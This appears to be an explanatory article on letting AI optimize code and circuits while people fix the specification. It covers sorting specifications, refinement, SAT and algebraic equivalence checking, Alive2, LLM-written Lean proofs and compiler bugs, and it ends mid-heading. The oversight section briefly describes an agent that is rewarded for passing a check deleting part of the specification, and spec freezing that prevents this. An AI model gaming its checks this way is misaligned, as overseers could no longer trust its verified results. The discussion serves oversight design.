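# Letting AI optimize the implementation while people fix the function: compilers, chip design, equivalence checking and refactoring

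## What does it mean to fix what a program or chip does and let an AI change only how?

A functional specification defines which outputs a program or circuit must give for which inputs. The implementation is the code, circuit or layout that carries out the specification. One specification can usually be implemented in many ways, which can differ enormously in speed, size and power use. For decades, engineers have left part of the choice between them to automatic tools. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions and rearranges them to run faster. A synthesis tool picks the logic gates for a circuit an engineer has described in code. A refactoring tool restructures a program without changing its behaviour.

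AI systems now do this work with far more freedom. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that proposes rewrites of programs and circuits and keeps the ones that score well, has become a regular tool in the design of Google's AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The next generation of those chips includes an AlphaEvolve circuit that the company's chief scientist calls counterintuitive. Engineers cannot easily confirm that such a circuit is correct by reading it, and AI agents already write code faster than people can review it. One answer is to keep people in charge of the specification and let the AI change only the implementation. How much this helps depends on exactly what stays fixed, as the example of a sorting routine shows.

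### What a sorting specification fixes

Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-checked proof, defines a correct sorting algorithm in one line. A function f sorts if, for every list l,

Permutation(l, f(l)) and Sorted(f(l)).

"Sorted" means that no element is greater than the one after it. "Permutation" means that the output holds the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. People tend to forget the permutation requirement. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay that recommends testing AI-written code against general properties, gives a sample test that feeds random lists to a sorting routine and checks only that the results are in order, so a routine that always returned an empty list would pass.

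The definition doesn't specify the method, running time or memory use. As Jaeger and Hardin (2009) explain in *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems*, formal methods compare a specification with an implementation as black boxes, so only inputs and outputs count and any two sorting algorithms are indistinguishable. Running time, memory use, power use and whatever an outsider can learn from timing are non-functional properties, meaning they aren't part of the input-output function. The same specification applies to hardware. A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of wires and comparators, and a designer may replace one network with a smaller one as long as the values still come out in order.

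The definition can also leave part of the output open. Suppose a help desk sorts three tickets by priority number: Ann's has priority 2, Bob's 1 and Cy's 2. Bob's ticket must come first, but Ann's and Cy's may follow in either order. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves that two sorted permutations of the same list of plain numbers are always identical. Both must begin with the smallest number, so one can remove that number from each and repeat the argument. The argument fails for tickets because two different tickets can share the lowest number. *Djinnlang* (2026) describes a programming language with a language model inside its compiler. To show that a sort has only one possible answer, the model must prove that the ordering is total, meaning that two elements can tie only if they are the same element.

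Two versions are equivalent if they give the same outputs for every allowed input. A new version refines an old version or a specification if it does only what that one allows, though it may settle choices that were left open. If Ann and Cy tie, a routine that puts Ann first and one that puts Cy first are not equivalent, but both refine a sorting specification that leaves the order of ties open. Jaeger and Hardin describe a specification as a family of possible implementations, and refinement as choosing one.

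The difference matters as soon as an existing program serves as the specification. The insertion sort in the textbook chapter places each element ahead of any equal ones already in the list, which keeps ties in their original order. An AI that must produce an equivalent program has to keep that order too, whether or not anyone wanted it, even if that makes the program slower. *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* (2022), an engineer's account of replacing the sorting routine in a widely used C++ library, reports that the version that preserves the order of ties was 10 to 15 percent slower than the one that does not, and needed extra memory in proportion to the length of the list.

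Both definitions cover only allowed inputs. C++ lets the caller supply the comparison used for sorting, but requires that it never rank an element ahead of itself. If a comparison broke this rule, the library's old sorting routine could work on 30 elements but crash on 31, because it switched to a different algorithm at that length. The crash didn't violate the language standard, which sets no requirements for such a case.

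With the tickets in hand, one can sort proposed changes into those that stay inside the specification and those that alter it.

| Change to the routine | Result for the three tickets | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Use quicksort in place of insertion sort | Bob, then Ann and Cy in either order | Optimization, if it saves time |
| Keep a second copy of the list to save time | Same tickets, in order | Optimization, even if memory use doubles |
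| Keep only one ticket per priority number | Bob, Ann | Changes the logic: Cy's ticket is gone |
| Put the largest number first | Ann, Cy, Bob | Changes the logic: the order is wrong |
| Return lists of over a million entries unsorted | Correct | Changes the logic: the specification covers every list |
| Wait ten minutes before answering | Correct, ten minutes late | Permitted, though nobody would call it an optimization |

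These verdicts apply only to this specification. If the help desk adds "tickets with the same priority stay in order of arrival", some versions of quicksort that the table lists as permitted become forbidden. A specification can also limit the amount of work. Since 2011 the C++ standard has required that the number of comparisons grow no faster than n log n, even in the worst case. People therefore decide what counts as logic and what counts as optimization, and their specifications sometimes leave out behavior they rely on. When Google's engineers prepared to change their sorting routine, they shuffled the input before each call to see what would break. A couple of thousand tests depended on an order of ties that C++ had never promised, and repairing them took around a year.

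### Three ways to hold the function fixed

An engineer who wants an AI to speed up a sort can restrict it to changes that cannot alter the function. Liu (2026), in *A New Gap Sequence for Shellsort*, did this with Shellsort, a sorting method from 1959. Shellsort makes several passes over a list, each with a smaller gap than the last. A pass with gap 5 sorts every fifth element among themselves, then repeats this from the next starting point. The final gap is always 1, which makes the last pass an ordinary insertion sort of the whole list. The output is therefore a sorted permutation of the input whatever the earlier gaps were, and the choice of those gaps affects only how much work the sort takes. Liu used a small neural network to guide edits to programs that generate gaps. A fixed rule discarded any gap that was out of range and always added the gap of 1.

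Over five runs, the search executed programs with 40,647 distinct behaviours, and no invalid program reached evaluation. On lists of ten million to a hundred million elements, the resulting gaps needed about 0.08 percent fewer operations than the best human-designed sequence in the comparison, and 60 percent fewer than one of the older classical ones. The practical gain over the best rival is therefore small, but the theoretical gain is larger. Liu proved that a version of the sequence, altered only at gaps beyond 10^1000, has a worst case that grows roughly as N^1.024, whereas the best earlier bound for a short, practical sequence was N^(4/3). Evidently, a search limited to a closed set of moves can make real discoveries. People have to establish once that the moves are safe, and afterwards no individual result needs a check for correctness. However, the search could never have left Shellsort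 for a different algorithm. The method also does not protect anything outside the specification, so different gaps can leave Ann and Cy in a different order.

Alternatively, the AI may propose any implementation, provided that it also supplies a proof. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) had agents look for a faster implementation of an existing program and prove the two equivalent. The agents could remove work, add shortcuts for common cases or replace the algorithm. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that people need not trust the model in such a scheme, because a proof assistant has a kernel, a small program that checks every step and rejects an incorrect proof wherever it came from. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, an essay from the team behind the proof assistant Lean, recommends using an inefficient but obviously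 correct program as the specification, then having the AI write a fast version and prove the two equivalent. For sorting, the specification could be insertion sort, which is slow. The proof does not show that the new version is faster. In the agentic study, whole applications sped up less than single functions did, and four of the scenarios did not improve.

The simplest approach is to let the AI propose anything and test what it produces. Google DeepMind (2023) did this with AlphaDev, a system that assembled short sorting routines one machine instruction at a time and earned reward for correct outputs and low running time. For the routine that sorts three elements, the tests covered every combination. This is feasible because a routine that only compares and moves its inputs treats 10, 30, 20 the same as 1, 3, 2, so only the relative order matters. Counting ties, three elements have 13 possible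 orders, and a routine that passes all 13 is effectively proved correct. Six elements have 4,683 orders and seven have 47,293. If a routine must sort lists of any length, the number of possible orders is unlimited, so tests can cover only a sample of them.

Testing a program on sample inputs leaves some doubt about whether it computes the right function, so somebody has to check it. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applied AlphaEvolve to code for computing on encrypted data. A human programmer still reviews the best program before merging it into the library, which means reading the implementation, the work people had hoped to avoid. The paper calls an automatic equivalence check for that code an unsolved research problem.

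### The argument for oversight

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs for a set of programs that check the answers of automated solvers. A human decides what to build and reviews each specification, but no human reviews the code or the proofs. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) likewise calls review of the proved statement "the one duty that remains human". The argument for leaving the implementation unread has five premises.

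1. People understand the specification.
2. The specification covers what matters to them.
3. The check that the implementation conforms to the specification is sound, meaning that it never accepts an implementation that does not conform.
4. The thing checked is the thing that runs.
5. The AI cannot change the specification or the check.

If all five hold, people do not need to read the implementation. Because the check is sound, a sorting routine that passes it conforms to the specification, and the machine runs that same routine. The AI could not change the specification or the check, so the specification is still the one people understood and approved. It contained everything they cared about, so reading the code could only tell them things they had already decided not to care about.

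For sorting, the easiest premise to grant is that people understand the specification, though understanding it still takes some work. The textbook chapter gives three formal definitions of "sorted", one about neighbouring elements and two about positions in the list, and a reader has to see that they are equivalent. *AI with Authority* concedes that formal statements are hard to read, and has the AI restate each one in simpler vocabulary for the human reviewer. It is harder to grant that the specification covers everything people want, because no proof checker can catch a mistake in the specification itself. If the specification requires the output to be sorted but not to contain the same elements as the input, a routine that always returns an empty list can be proved correct.

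Soundness allows a checker to reject correct work, which in Philipp's system only reduces coverage. Ensuring that the checked version matches the running one is more demanding. A proof about a sorting program's source code holds for the running program only if the compiler translates the code correctly. Philipp's list of components that must still be trusted includes the compilers, the programs that read input files and part of the verification tool. Attacks on the hardware and the operating system are outside its scope.

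The last premise is there because an agent rewarded for passing the check could delete the word "permutation", which is easier than writing a good sort. Philipp therefore freezes each specification after review, and the software environment blocks the implementing agents from editing it, so the protection doesn't depend on their following an instruction. Freezing keeps a specification as it was when people approved it, but Philipp notes that a wrong specification can be frozen too.

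The sections that follow test these premises.

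## How can a machine establish that two versions do the same thing?

People can safely skip reading an implementation only if it has passed a sound check against the specification. Such checks exist for circuits and run largely without human help. They are easiest to understand for combinational circuits, which have no memory, so their outputs depend only on their current inputs.

### Comparing two small circuits

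Suppose an engineer has designed a circuit that computes (a and b) or (a and c), where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. It needs three gates. An AI proposes a and (b or c), which needs two. Graz University of Technology's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* (2022) give the standard way to compare them:

1. Write each circuit as a logical formula.
2. Join the two formulas with exclusive-or, which gives 1 exactly when its two inputs differ.
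3. Translate the result into the form that a SAT solver reads. A SAT solver is a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none.
4. If the solver finds such values, they are an input on which the circuits differ. If it proves that there are none, the circuits are equivalent.

To translate a circuit, a tool gives every wire its own variable and describes every gate with a few short conditions called clauses. The gate x = p AND q becomes "x is 0 or p is 1", "x is 0 or q is 1", and "p is 0 or q is 0 or x is 1". The list of clauses grows in proportion to the size of the circuit, whereas a truth table doubles with every extra input.

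For this pair, the solver has to find inputs that make one circuit output 1 and the other 0. If the original outputs 1, then a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, so the new circuit also outputs 1. If the new circuit outputs 1, then again a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1, so at least one of the original's AND gates outputs 1, which makes the original output 1. Both cases contradict the requirement that the outputs differ, so the formula has no solution and the circuits are equivalent.

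If the AI mixes up the operators and proposes a or (b and c), the solver can return the inputs a = 1, b = 0, c = 0, for which the original outputs 0 and the new circuit outputs 1.

| a | b | c | Original: (a and b) or (a and c) | Rewrite: a and (b or c) | Faulty rewrite: a or (b and c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
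| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The faulty circuit gives the correct output for six of the eight inputs, so someone who tested two random inputs would miss the fault more than half the time.

Real circuits have many outputs, so the tool puts an exclusive-or gate on each pair of matching outputs and feeds the results into one large OR gate. Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. The two versions are equivalent if the miter's output can never be 1.

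### When there are too many inputs to try

With three one-bit inputs, a machine can try all eight combinations. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Trying a billion billion of them per second would take around ten trillion years. A SAT solver can do better because a single step of reasoning can rule out a huge number of inputs.

Large circuits need further techniques, such as SAT sweeping, which makes use of the many intermediate results that two versions of a circuit usually share. The tool runs both circuits on random inputs and records which internal wires carried the same value every time. Starting near the inputs, it then uses the solver to try to prove that each suspected pair always matches, and merges the pairs it has proved. Each merge makes the two circuits share more, so there may be little left to prove when the tool reaches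 the outputs.

Automated equivalence checking can still fail on multipliers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* that modern SAT solvers cannot prove in 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers agree on the middle bit of their result. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) includes a benchmark that mostly compares 16-bit multipliers, and the baseline solver solved none of its four validation problems. The general problem of combinational equivalence is coNP-complete. A single input on which two circuits differ disproves equivalence and can be checked quickly, but every known method of proving equivalence takes exponential time on some circuits.

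One alternative for small arithmetic circuits uses probabilities. Let a be 1 with probability 1/3, b with probability 1/5 and c with probability 1/17. The eight rows of the table above then have probabilities 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and so on up to 128/255, in some order. Since each row's numerator is a different power of two, the probability that a circuit outputs 1 determines exactly which rows give 1. This probability is 21/255 for the original circuit and for the correct rewrite, and 87/255 for the faulty one. The numerator is in effect the whole truth table written in binary, so the method is exact but needs a lot of memory. For two 16-bit operands, each wire needs 2^32 bits, or half a gigabyte.

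Chen and colleagues say this method settles the middle bit of the 16-bit multipliers in four minutes. They built a tool that chooses between it and a SAT solver for each pair of wires. In one industrial circuit, the solver could not prove ten pairs within an hour, but the probability method proved them all, the slowest in a little over two minutes. For 16 other pairs, the reverse was true. Across 50 industrial circuits, the combined tool proved 23 more than a leading existing checker.

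For 64-bit operands the truth table is out of reach, but algebra helps. Treat 0 and 1 as numbers. Then "x and y" is the product xy, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is x + y − xy. Since x is always 0 or 1, one may also replace x² by x. The original circuit from the example becomes

ab + ac − (ab)(ac) = ab + ac − abc,

and its rewrite becomes

a(b + c − bc) = ab + ac − abc.

The polynomials match, so the circuits are equivalent. The faulty version gives a + bc − abc.

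This method can check a multiplier against multiplication itself, without a second circuit. If the output bits are s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the number they represent is S = s₀ + 2s₁ + 4s₂ + …, and likewise for the operands A and B. The tool starts from S − A·B and replaces each gate's variable with its polynomial, working back from the outputs to the inputs. If everything cancels, the circuit multiplies correctly. The specification is a formula that any reader can understand, so the first premise of the oversight argument holds about as well as it can.

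In multipliers with certain fast adders in their last stage, the polynomials grow large before they cancel. Some tools therefore replace the fast adder with a simple one and use a SAT solver to prove that the replacement is equivalent. Others guess simple equations between wires and use the solver to prove each guess. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) turns both approaches into complete proofs for the proof assistant Lean. Previously, one program checked the algebra and another checked the solver's work, but nothing ensured that both checks were about the same circuit. Now Lean reads the circuit file itself and combines the two parts into one theorem. The method worked for all 192 multipliers with 64-bit operands in a benchmark set, and Lean checked each theorem in under seven minutes.

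### Circuits with memory

Most chips contain registers, which hold bits from one clock cycle to the next, so the same input can give different outputs at different times. If both versions have the same registers, a tool can match them and cut the circuits there, treating the stored bits as extra inputs and the bits about to be stored as extra outputs. The remaining problem is combinational. Engineers can often compare RTL with the netlist made from it in this way. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) lists that comparison among the routine steps of chip design. Researchers now also run equivalence checks on RTL that an AI has rewritten.

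If an optimization has changed the registers, the tool must use sequential equivalence checking, which has to show that the outputs agree in every cycle for every sequence of inputs. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 every fourth clock cycle can be built in two ways. One version stores a two-bit count that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and repeats, and it outputs 1 when the count is 3. The other has four registers, numbered 0 to 3, exactly one of which holds a 1. The 1 moves one place per cycle, and the circuit outputs the value in register 3.

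No register in one version corresponds to a register in the other. A proof therefore needs an invariant, a statement that is true in every cycle. Here the invariant is that if the counter is at k, register k holds the 1 and the others hold 0. The tool has to show that the invariant is true after a reset, that it stays true from one cycle to the next, and that the outputs agree whenever it is true. Each of these checks is again a combinational question. Without the invariant, the tool could not rule out a state in which all four registers hold 0, and from that state the second circuit would never output 1 again.

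Finding an invariant is the hard part. Checking every state instead soon becomes impossible, since 300 one-bit registers have 2^300 combinations of values, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Zheng and colleagues identify this state explosion as a main limit on formal methods for hardware.

### Compilers and undefined behaviour

Translation validation is the software counterpart of the miter. It checks a compiler's individual results by comparing a function before optimization with the same function afterwards. Proving the whole compiler correct would be impractical for LLVM, which processes C, C++, Rust and Swift, applies many optimizations one after another, and has 2.6 million lines of code. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known translation validation tool for LLVM. Researchers now also use the tool to screen optimizations proposed by language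 models.

Compilers regularly change what a program does in ways the language permits, so Alive2 cannot simply check that two versions are equivalent. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr give the example of a function that divides x by y. An optimized version returns 8888 if y is 0 and divides otherwise. LLVM does not define the result of division by zero, so any result is acceptable and the change is legal. The reverse change is illegal because it would remove the guarantee that the function returns 8888 when y is 0.

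The correct condition is therefore refinement. LLVM distinguishes two kinds of undefined behaviour. The immediate kind, such as division by zero, allows the program to do anything at all. The milder kind produces a "poison" value, which marks the result of a calculation as meaningless and spreads to everything calculated from it. A new version refines an old one if, for every input:

- where the old version triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the new one may do anything;
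- where the old version returns poison, the new one may return any value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour;
- where the old version returns an ordinary value, the new one returns the same value.

These rules explain why a C compiler may replace x*2/2 with x for signed integers but not for unsigned ones. Unsigned arithmetic is fully defined, and a 32-bit result that is too large wraps around, so 2^32 becomes 0. If x is 2^31, then x*2 wraps to 0 and x*2/2 is 0, but the shortened version returns 2^31, and one such input is enough to make the rewrite invalid.

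Replacing x*2/2 with x is a valid refinement for signed integers in C, even though the two versions can return different results. If x*2 does not overflow, x*2/2 is exactly x. If it does overflow, the result is undefined in C, and LLVM treats the product as poison, so the new version may return anything in its place. For example, if x is 1,500,000,000, the product is 3,000,000,000, which exceeds the largest signed 32-bit number, 2,147,483,647. On an ordinary processor the unoptimized code would probably wrap around and return −647,483,648, while the optimized code returns 1,500,000,000. The reverse rewrite is not valid, because replacing x with x*2/2 would introduce poison where there was an ordinary value before.

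Compiler writers get such cases wrong too. Lopes and colleagues found that LLVM sometimes regrouped a sum a + b + c + d of signed 8-bit numbers as (a + c) + (b + d) to do two additions at once. With a = 100, b = −100, c = 100 and d = −100, adding from left to right gives 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in the signed 8-bit range of −128 to 127. The regrouped version first computes 100 + 100 = 200, which is too large and produces poison.

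Alive2 translates both functions into formulas for an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic and other theories. The solver then searches for an input that violates refinement. By running the tool over LLVM's own test suite, whose tests seldom fail, the researchers found and reported 47 new bugs. In some cases it wasn't clear what the correct behaviour would have been. LLVM's English-language manual allowed at least five readings of how one common instruction should treat poison, and different parts of the compiler relied on different readings. An equivalence checker is of little use until people agree on what the reference version means, and hundreds of expert developers had not agreed in this case. The work led to eight changes to the manual.

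Loops are a more serious limit. Alive2 copies out the body of a loop a fixed number of times and checks only runs that finish within that many iterations, so it misses any bug that appears only later. In a test on 36 known LLVM bugs, it caught 29. Two of the seven misses involved loops, one that ran about 65,000 times and one that was infinite. The other five came from a simplifying assumption about memory. Alive2's designers wanted above all to avoid false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many. Someone who relies on a checker instead of reading an AI's code would want a tool that rejects any change it cannot fully prove correct.

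Such a tool would reject many changes. In the same study, Alive2 compared about 24,000 pairs of functions from five programs, including the database SQLite. It proved 5,364 pairs correct, found 84 violations and ran out of time on 5,472 pairs. More than half of all pairs used features it did not support. Giving the solver five minutes instead of one increased the number of proofs by less than 5 percent. These figures are from 2021 and the tool has improved since, but time limits remain a problem. However, if people treat a timeout as a rejection, they only miss a possible optimization.

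### Rewrite rules proved in advance

People can prove a rule once and let the compiler apply it wherever its precondition holds, instead of checking every result. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a classic example. If C is a power of two, the compiler may replace x × C with a shift of x to the left by log₂ C places, which takes less computation. One component of LLVM alone has more than 50,000 lines of code for such local rules.

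A proof of a rule can be very short. Write ⊕ for bitwise exclusive-or and & for bitwise "and". A compiler may replace

((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 by (x & 94) ⊕ 53.

By the distributive law, (x ⊕ 173) & 94 equals (x & 94) ⊕ (173 & 94), and 173 & 94 is 12. The expression is therefore (x & 94) ⊕ 12 ⊕ 57, which simplifies to (x & 94) ⊕ 53. The same argument works for any constants.

With many rules, the order in which a compiler applies them starts to matter. Suppose a programmer has guaranteed that x*2 never overflows, and the compiler meets x*2/2. If it first turns x*2 into a shift and throws the old form away, a rule that cancels the multiplication against the division no longer finds anything to match. Equality saturation avoids this by throwing nothing away. It keeps a growing collection of expressions, sorted into groups whose members it knows to be equal, and applies every rule to everything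 in the collection. The shift joins the group, and x*2/2 stays available for the derivation

(x*2)/2 = x*(2/2) = x*1 = x.

The first step uses the rule that (y*m)/n equals y*(m/n) if n divides m and nothing overflows. At the end, the tool picks the member of the group that takes the least computation, which is x. To compare two programs, it checks whether they end up in the same group.

This makes every result correct by construction, as long as the rules are correct. It also limits what the tool can find. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* notes that egg, a widely used library for equality saturation, can explore only the consequences of the rules it is given, much as Liu's search could not leave Shellsort. Lopes and colleagues add that such tools prove only equivalence. On their own, these tools cannot justify a change that is legal only because the old behaviour was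 undefined.

### Why no checker can handle every program

No algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent for all pairs of programs with unlimited loops and memory. Given any program P, we can write one program that returns 0 immediately and another that runs P first and then returns 0. These two programs are equivalent exactly if P eventually stops. A checker that always gave the right answer could therefore determine whether any program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

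As a result, a checker has to give something up. It can restrict the programs it accepts, check loops only up to some bound, or sometimes fail to answer. Alive2 does all three. According to a reply in the discussion below Lopes and Regehr's post, bounding the loops makes Alive2's problem decidable, though it is often still too hard to solve in practice.

Undecidability means that no single procedure works for every pair of programs, but a given pair may still be provable. An engineer who has rewritten a loop usually knows why the new version is right, and could write the reason down as a proof if it did not take so long. Language models have begun to take over the work of writing these proofs.

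### Proofs written by language models

Largely the same group that studied rewrite rules built Trivet, a system in which a language model writes proofs and Lean checks them (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*). An ordinary program first turns the two versions of a function into a Lean theorem stating that the new version refines the old. It also handles the routine cases, such as those where the old version triggers undefined behaviour and the new one may therefore do anything. The language model then tries to prove the remaining cases, while in parallel a model looks for an input on which refinement fails. The first attempt to pass Lean's check determines the result. The model may not alter the theorem or the two functions, or leave any step unproved.

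One of their examples replaces a loop with a single division. The old code computes n/a, rounded down, then counts how often it can subtract b from the result. The new code computes n/(a*b) directly. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the loop starts at 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, and 100/12 rounded down is also 8. To prove this for all inputs and any number of rounds, the model had to find an invariant. Let x be what is left and q the count so far. Each round raises q by one and lowers x/b by one, so q + x/b, with the division rounded down, never changes. Alive2 could have checked such a loop only up to a fixed number of rounds.

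Trivet settled 147 of 148 cases taken from LLVM, half of them valid and half invalid. The exception was an invalid change to a loop. Thirty of the valid changes had no loops and a fixed number size. Alive2 proved 20 of these and ran out of time on the other ten, even with two hours for each. For example, Alive2 could not prove that (x/y)*y is never greater than x for 32-bit unsigned numbers, which Trivet proved in under six minutes. Trivet also proved 30 changes for every permissible number size at once, which Alive2 cannot do.

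The comparison somewhat favors Trivet because the researchers chose half of the 30 cases for being hard for solvers like the one in Alive2. On each of the 15 easy cases, Alive2 took less than a second, while Trivet typically took almost eight minutes. So far, Trivet handles only integer code without memory operations, and any loops must have one simple shape and be removed entirely in the new version. It probably makes sense to try the solver first and use the language model when the solver can't reach an answer.

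In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, agents worked on a larger scale and wrote both the faster programs and the proofs. Given 189 small reference programs in Lean, they found faster versions of 156 and proved them equivalent. The median speedup was 12 percent, but some rewrites replaced an exponentially slow recursion with an efficient algorithm. The agents also proved 92 rewrites inside 17 complete applications, which an AI had first translated into Lean from C, C++, Go or Rust. The translations were only tested against the originals, so the proofs show that the fast Lean version is equivalent to the slow one, but not that either is equivalent to the original application.

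The study also describes a way to exploit special cases while preserving equivalence. Suppose a fast routine g gives the same result as the original f whenever some condition P holds. A routine that tests P, then calls g if P holds and f otherwise, gives the same result as f on every input. For a sort, P could be "the list is already in order" and g could return the list unchanged.

Lean can prove things only about programs whose meaning somebody has described in Lean. In *LARK* (2026), which deals with code that runs on graphics chips, human experts settle and check that description in advance: a model of the machine, the effect of each instruction, and a translator that turns a program into Lean. AI agents then prove that a particular program computes what the corresponding operation in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, is supposed to compute. The agents supply none of the definitions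 the proof depends on, so they cannot make the proof easier by changing them.

### Do the models' own explanations hold up?

The model can be wrong about whether its new version is equivalent, although asking it and reading its explanation would take much less work. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) show how this can happen in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, using a program that draws one row of pixels of the Mandelbrot set. For each pixel, the program starts with x = 0 and y = 0 and repeatedly replaces x by x² − y² + cx and y by 2xy + cy, where cx and cy are the pixel's coordinates. It stops when x² + y² reaches a bound or after a maximum number of steps. The optimized version stores the squares and computes 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y², which saves multiplications.

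The two versions are equivalent, but the original resets x and y at the end of each pixel if another one follows, while the optimized version resets them at the start of the next pixel. The researchers asked two strong models, Opus-5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, three times each whether the programs were equivalent, and all six answers were correct. The explanations they examined were plausible but had gaps in the same place. Opus-5.5 wrote that x and y are equal in both programs whenever the outer loop begins a new round. This is false when cx = 1, cy = 0 and each pixel takes three steps, so that x goes from 0 to 1, 2 and 5. When the outer loop reaches the second pixel, the original has already reset x to 0, but the optimized version still has 5. GPT-6.1-Sol wrote that the resets correspond for every pixel, but it never said how the two programs are related between resets, which the rest of its argument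 needed.

A correct proof has to treat three situations separately. Before the first pixel, x and y are 0 in both versions. Between pixels, they are 0 only in the original. After the last pixel, the two versions have the same values again. When the researchers asked for a proof that a program could check, GPT-6.1-Sol produced one at the first attempt. Opus-5.5 did so after the system prompted it to justify a claim it had assumed, and it then supplied the three cases.

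In the full experiment, five models worked on 200 pairs of programs in two small invented languages. One language used unfamiliar symbols for ordinary operations, and the other also reversed the conditions of loops and branches, so that the models could not rely on familiar patterns. When answering in free text, the models gave the right verdict in 90.6 percent of cases, but their proofs passed the check in only 56.4 percent. When they received feedback from the checker on what was wrong and could try again, the pass rate rose to 79.7 percent overall, and from 54.5 to 97.5 percent for Opus-5.5.

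Bad reasoning explains only part of the gap between verdicts and proofs, because 170 of the 436 proofs that failed at first were in a form the checker could not read. The 90.6 percent score is little evidence of whether the models can spot a faulty rewrite. All 200 pairs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100 percent.

An accepted proof also guarantees less here than in Lean. Models could leave steps as assumptions for a solver to confirm. On the tasks that both models completed, such assumptions covered about 7 percent of the program statements for GPT-6.1-Sol and 77 percent for the weaker GPT-6-Luna. The solver, like Alive2, worked with numbers of fixed size and followed loops only up to a bound. It still caught mistakes that the models missed. When asked to judge individual claims from their own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 that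 the solver had refuted.

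## Do compilers that use AI preserve what a program means?

A compiler is supposed to preserve the meaning that the language standard gives the source code. Programmers often interpret the code differently from the standard, so a compiler can surprise them either by breaking the standard or by following it. Both kinds of surprise occurred long before compilers used AI, and they are the baseline for judging the newer tools.

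### Compilers without AI

In 2009, a network driver in the Linux kernel read a field through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null and, if so, returning an error. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour in C, so the compiler, GCC, could assume that the pointer was not null after the read, and it deleted the check as redundant. In most programs this makes no difference, because reading through a null pointer crashes them first. In the kernel, however, an attacker could sometimes place data at address zero. The read then succeeded, and without the check the kernel used the attacker's data. A security researcher published a working attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

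GCC's deletion of the check followed the C standard, and a refinement checker such as Alive2 would accept it. The kernel developers moved the read below the check and began compiling with an option that makes GCC keep such checks, which in effect holds it to a stricter specification than the C standard. The standard also sets no requirements on running time, so a compiler can follow it and still add timing leaks to code that had none.

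Compilers also have bugs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, spent three years feeding random valid programs to C compilers and reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs. This included a compiler with a machine-checked proof, though its faults lay outside the proved part. Such bugs are now harder to find, but they still exist. *GapForge* (2026) compiled generated programs at four levels of optimization, compared the results, and found one silent fault in GCC and three in LLVM.

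In August 2025, a compiler fault changed the answers of an AI model. Language models compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then draw one of the more likely tokens at random. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traces the fault to XLA, the compiler that translates machine-learning programs for Google's TPU chips. Anthropic used a fast routine called approximate top-k to find the most likely tokens, but in some configurations the compiled routine returned completely wrong ones. InfoQ (2025) reports that the fault affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Two unrelated problems degraded answers in the same period, which made users' complaints hard to interpret.

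A workaround for a different compiler problem had been hiding this one. The models computed their probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but XLA is allowed by default to carry out some steps in 32 bits. Two steps that should have identified the same token as most likely therefore used slightly different numbers, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had used the workaround since December 2024. When its engineers fixed the mismatch in August and removed the workaround, they exposed the fault in top-k. They rolled back the change and switched to an exact top-k, which is slightly slower.

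Extra precision can defeat the purpose of a program. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes code that measures rounding error by rounding a number x to 16 bits and subtracting the result from x. For x = 0.1, the answer should be about 0.000024. XLA skipped the rounding and kept everything in 32 bits, so it subtracted x from itself and got 0 for all 131,072 numbers in the calculation.

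Google tests XLA with more than 40,000 test definitions, and one pass over the full suite runs well over a million tests. Silent faults still get through, and a campaign to find them has led to fixes for more than 142 bugs so far, according to Cano and colleagues. In one case, a program wrote a value to position 5 of a list with 300 places, and the compiled version also overwrote position 261. For speed, the compiled code compared the target position with a list of all positions, but it stored each position in 8 bits, where 261 wraps around to 5.

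### A model that chooses among legal decisions

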